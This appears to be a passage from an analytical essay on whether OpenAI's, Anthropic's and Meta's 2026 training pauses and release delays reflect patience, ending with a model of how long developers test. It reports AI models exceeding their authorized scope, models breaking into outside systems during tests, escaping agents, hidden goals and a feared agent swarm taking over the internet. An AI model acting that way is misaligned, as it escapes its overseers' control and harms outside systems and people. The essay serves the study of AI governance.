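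Neither pause required much patience. An agent that escapes can do damage the same day, and the victim may find out within a week. Even at an effective discount rate of 88 percent, the top of the range estimated for OpenAI, a loss a month away is discounted by only 7 percent.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on September 28. OpenAI later confirmed that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model. A business would probably not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could have made this decision for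 commercial reasons alone.

Fear of the authorities may have contributed to all three decisions. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came too late to cause the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated something like it.

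In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16 fall short of that promise. He also notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's promise. That suggests OpenAI cared more about the government's expectations than about its reputation for keeping its word, although nobody had forced it to admit these particular evaluators.

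### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model was probably the longest of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic limited it to selected partners in April, then released a similar model with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June.

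Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it felt it was ahead of its competitors. Giving up part of a lead is a real sacrifice, but delaying is easier for a company that is ahead. Anthropic also would not have had to think far into the future to see a reason for the delay, since criminals could have started using the model within days of its release.

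On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. Its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four models had reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. As at OpenAI, the danger was immediate. How much Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate without knowing how much other training continued.

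The pretraining delay is better evidence of patience, because no incident prompted it. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its October prospectus. The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, and said the delay was also meant to improve alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

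Protecting the weights and working on alignment require different amounts of patience. A thief could sell the weights or use them to compete with Anthropic, so even a company that cared only about next year's profits would want to protect them. Alignment work may prevent faults that would take years to surface. How much of the six weeks each purpose required is not public.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If they stay there, the reassignment may set Anthropic back more than the delay, because it also slows later models. Smaller research projects continue, however, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they will make up for some of the lost time.

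Outsiders cannot check the schedule because, as the sceptical blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The blog still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another doubts that Amodei would sacrifice people's trust in Anthropic for so little unless superintelligence were only months away. The same reasoning applies to a repeated game with a known last round, where a reputation loses value as the end approaches.

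Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the change in price may not be a reliable measure of what the delay cost the company. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI added the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. If investors did reward the announcement, Anthropic gained from the delay immediately and needed no patience.

Less is known about Meta. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. Without the original release date, one can't estimate what Meta gave up by delaying. A company whose model isn't ready also has an obvious reason to describe the delay as caution.

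### Promises to hold back

Anthropic weakened its written commitments in the year when it delayed most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, dropped the promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own, but that pacing has to cover the whole industry.

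Dropping the promise suggests that Anthropic expected its rivals to keep racing. It is only weak evidence of impatience, because even a perfectly patient player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma defects against a rival who always defects. Concern for the public can also lead a developer to drop such a promise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if a rival does. If that developer stopped alone, a bad outcome would become more likely.

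On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

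He said he spoke up because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. It takes little patience to want to avoid a disaster that soon. At a discount rate of 61 percent a year, the top of the range estimated for Anthropic, losing a dollar in nine months is equivalent to losing 63 cents today.

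Amodei called for more restraint as progress accelerated, which suggests he was motivated more by direct concern about harm than by fear of lost customers or retaliation. If that fear were the main reason for restraint, faster progress should have weakened that reason, since less time would remain in which to suffer the loss. However, a company that expected its stakes to grow quickly might also call for more restraint.

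The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a widely signed public statement. Signing such a statement requires giving up much less than delaying a model does. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave up more, leaving before his equity vested, according to NDTV. But his resignation is evidence about his own priorities, and the company did not change course after he left.

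On listing day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Unlike the February policy, this promise contains no exception for a company without a lead. It is still easy to keep, because Anthropic decides when its systems are safe enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

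According to the second essay, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. Anthropic is thus prepared to wait four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. Its patience is the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects fear of falling behind.

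Lobbying is also evidence, because a company that wants strict rules has to ask for them in private too. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a weaker bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. Under that draft, a court could block a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only to avert an imminent disaster, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. A developer that feared slow, hidden faults would want the law to cover them, but the word "imminent" would exclude most of them.

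### Separating patience from other motives

The judgments in this table concern the strongest alternatives to patience for each step.

| Step | Time given up | Alternatives that fit well | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Two weeks, then 11 days | Fear of legal action; concern about harm | Whether it also pauses after a near miss that outsiders would never discover |
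| GPT-6.1 Astra | At most seven weeks | A poor product; fear of legal action | Whether trial customers wanted the model |
| Mythos | About four months | A comfortable lead; concern about harm | Whether Anthropic waits as long when it is behind |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Several weeks | Fear of legal action; concern about harm | Internal discussion at the time |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Protecting its property; expected legislation; the normal training cycle | Original schedules, and records of how it used its computers |
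| Meta's Muse delay | Unknown | A poor product; fear of legal action | Planned release date and test results |

The political explanation for the pretraining delay is based on its timing. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on CNBC, points out that the delay is due to end in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. If Anthropic mainly wanted to impress new legislators, it would have little reason to extend the delay once they had set their priorities. If it extends the delay while a rival moves ahead, both the political explanation and the idea that Anthropic has a comfortable lead become less plausible.

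Concern about harm is the hardest motive to separate from patience, since both lead a developer to be careful. But only a developer that cares about the victims would try to prevent faults that nobody could trace to it. An embedded evaluator could look for this difference by comparing the effort a developer spends on traceable and untraceable faults.

Patience can also lead a company away from restraint. Exame reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the companies were debating whether to keep some future models inside the lab. Withholding a finished model gives up immediate sales, which an impatient company would avoid. But the developer may be using the model to build its successor faster, so outsiders would have to know how the model is used before they could treat the decision as a sign of caution.

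### Testing time before release

The time a developer spends testing each model could provide a regular measure of its patience, but the available figures are patchy. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, completing them in a single week. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) found that staff and outside testers had only days with the latest models, compared with several months earlier. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automated tests. Growing impatience would also explain it, as would competition that made each week of delay more damaging to the company.

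CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models might develop so quickly that it could not fully evaluate and safeguard them.

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose another week of testing costs c, and testing removes the remaining expected loss, initially D, at a continuous rate a per week. The loss would come L years later. The developer stops when another week costs more than the discounted loss it would prevent, which happens after

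n = [ln(aD/c) − ρL]/a weeks.

Suppose a is 0.2. A rise of 10 percentage points in ρ then shortens testing by about five days for a fault that surfaces after eighteen months, and by two and a half weeks for one that surfaces after five years. If the cost of a week's delay doubles instead, testing for either fault falls by three and a half weeks. Researchers could use this difference to help distinguish impatience from competition, because impatience should mainly reduce tests for slow faults, such as hidden goals, while competition should reduce all tests about equally. Since developers run many tests side by side, hours of work would be a better measure of testing than calendar days.

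The same model predicts how testing should respond to events that change a developer's patience:

- If a funding round lowers the hazard of running out of cash from 20 to 3 percent a year, testing for a fault with an eighteen-month lag should grow by about nine days.
- If the median forecast for transformative AI moves from three years to one, and no record survives its arrival, testing for the same fault should shrink by about three and a half weeks.
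- After a stock-market listing, tests that investors cannot see should shrink if short-term pressure from shareholders matters, while visible tests should change little.

With only a few major releases a year, a change of nine days would be hard to distinguish from chance. Models also differ in how dangerous they are, so a study would have to compare similar updates from before and after the event, and do the same for a developer that the event did not affect. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so its next similar updates could allow a first comparison.

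Such a study would need the date training ended, the date each group of testers received the model, and the number of hours they spent on each danger. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, and releases it. If regulators recorded those dates, they could see whether testing got shorter before a funding round or after a leader's forecast changed.
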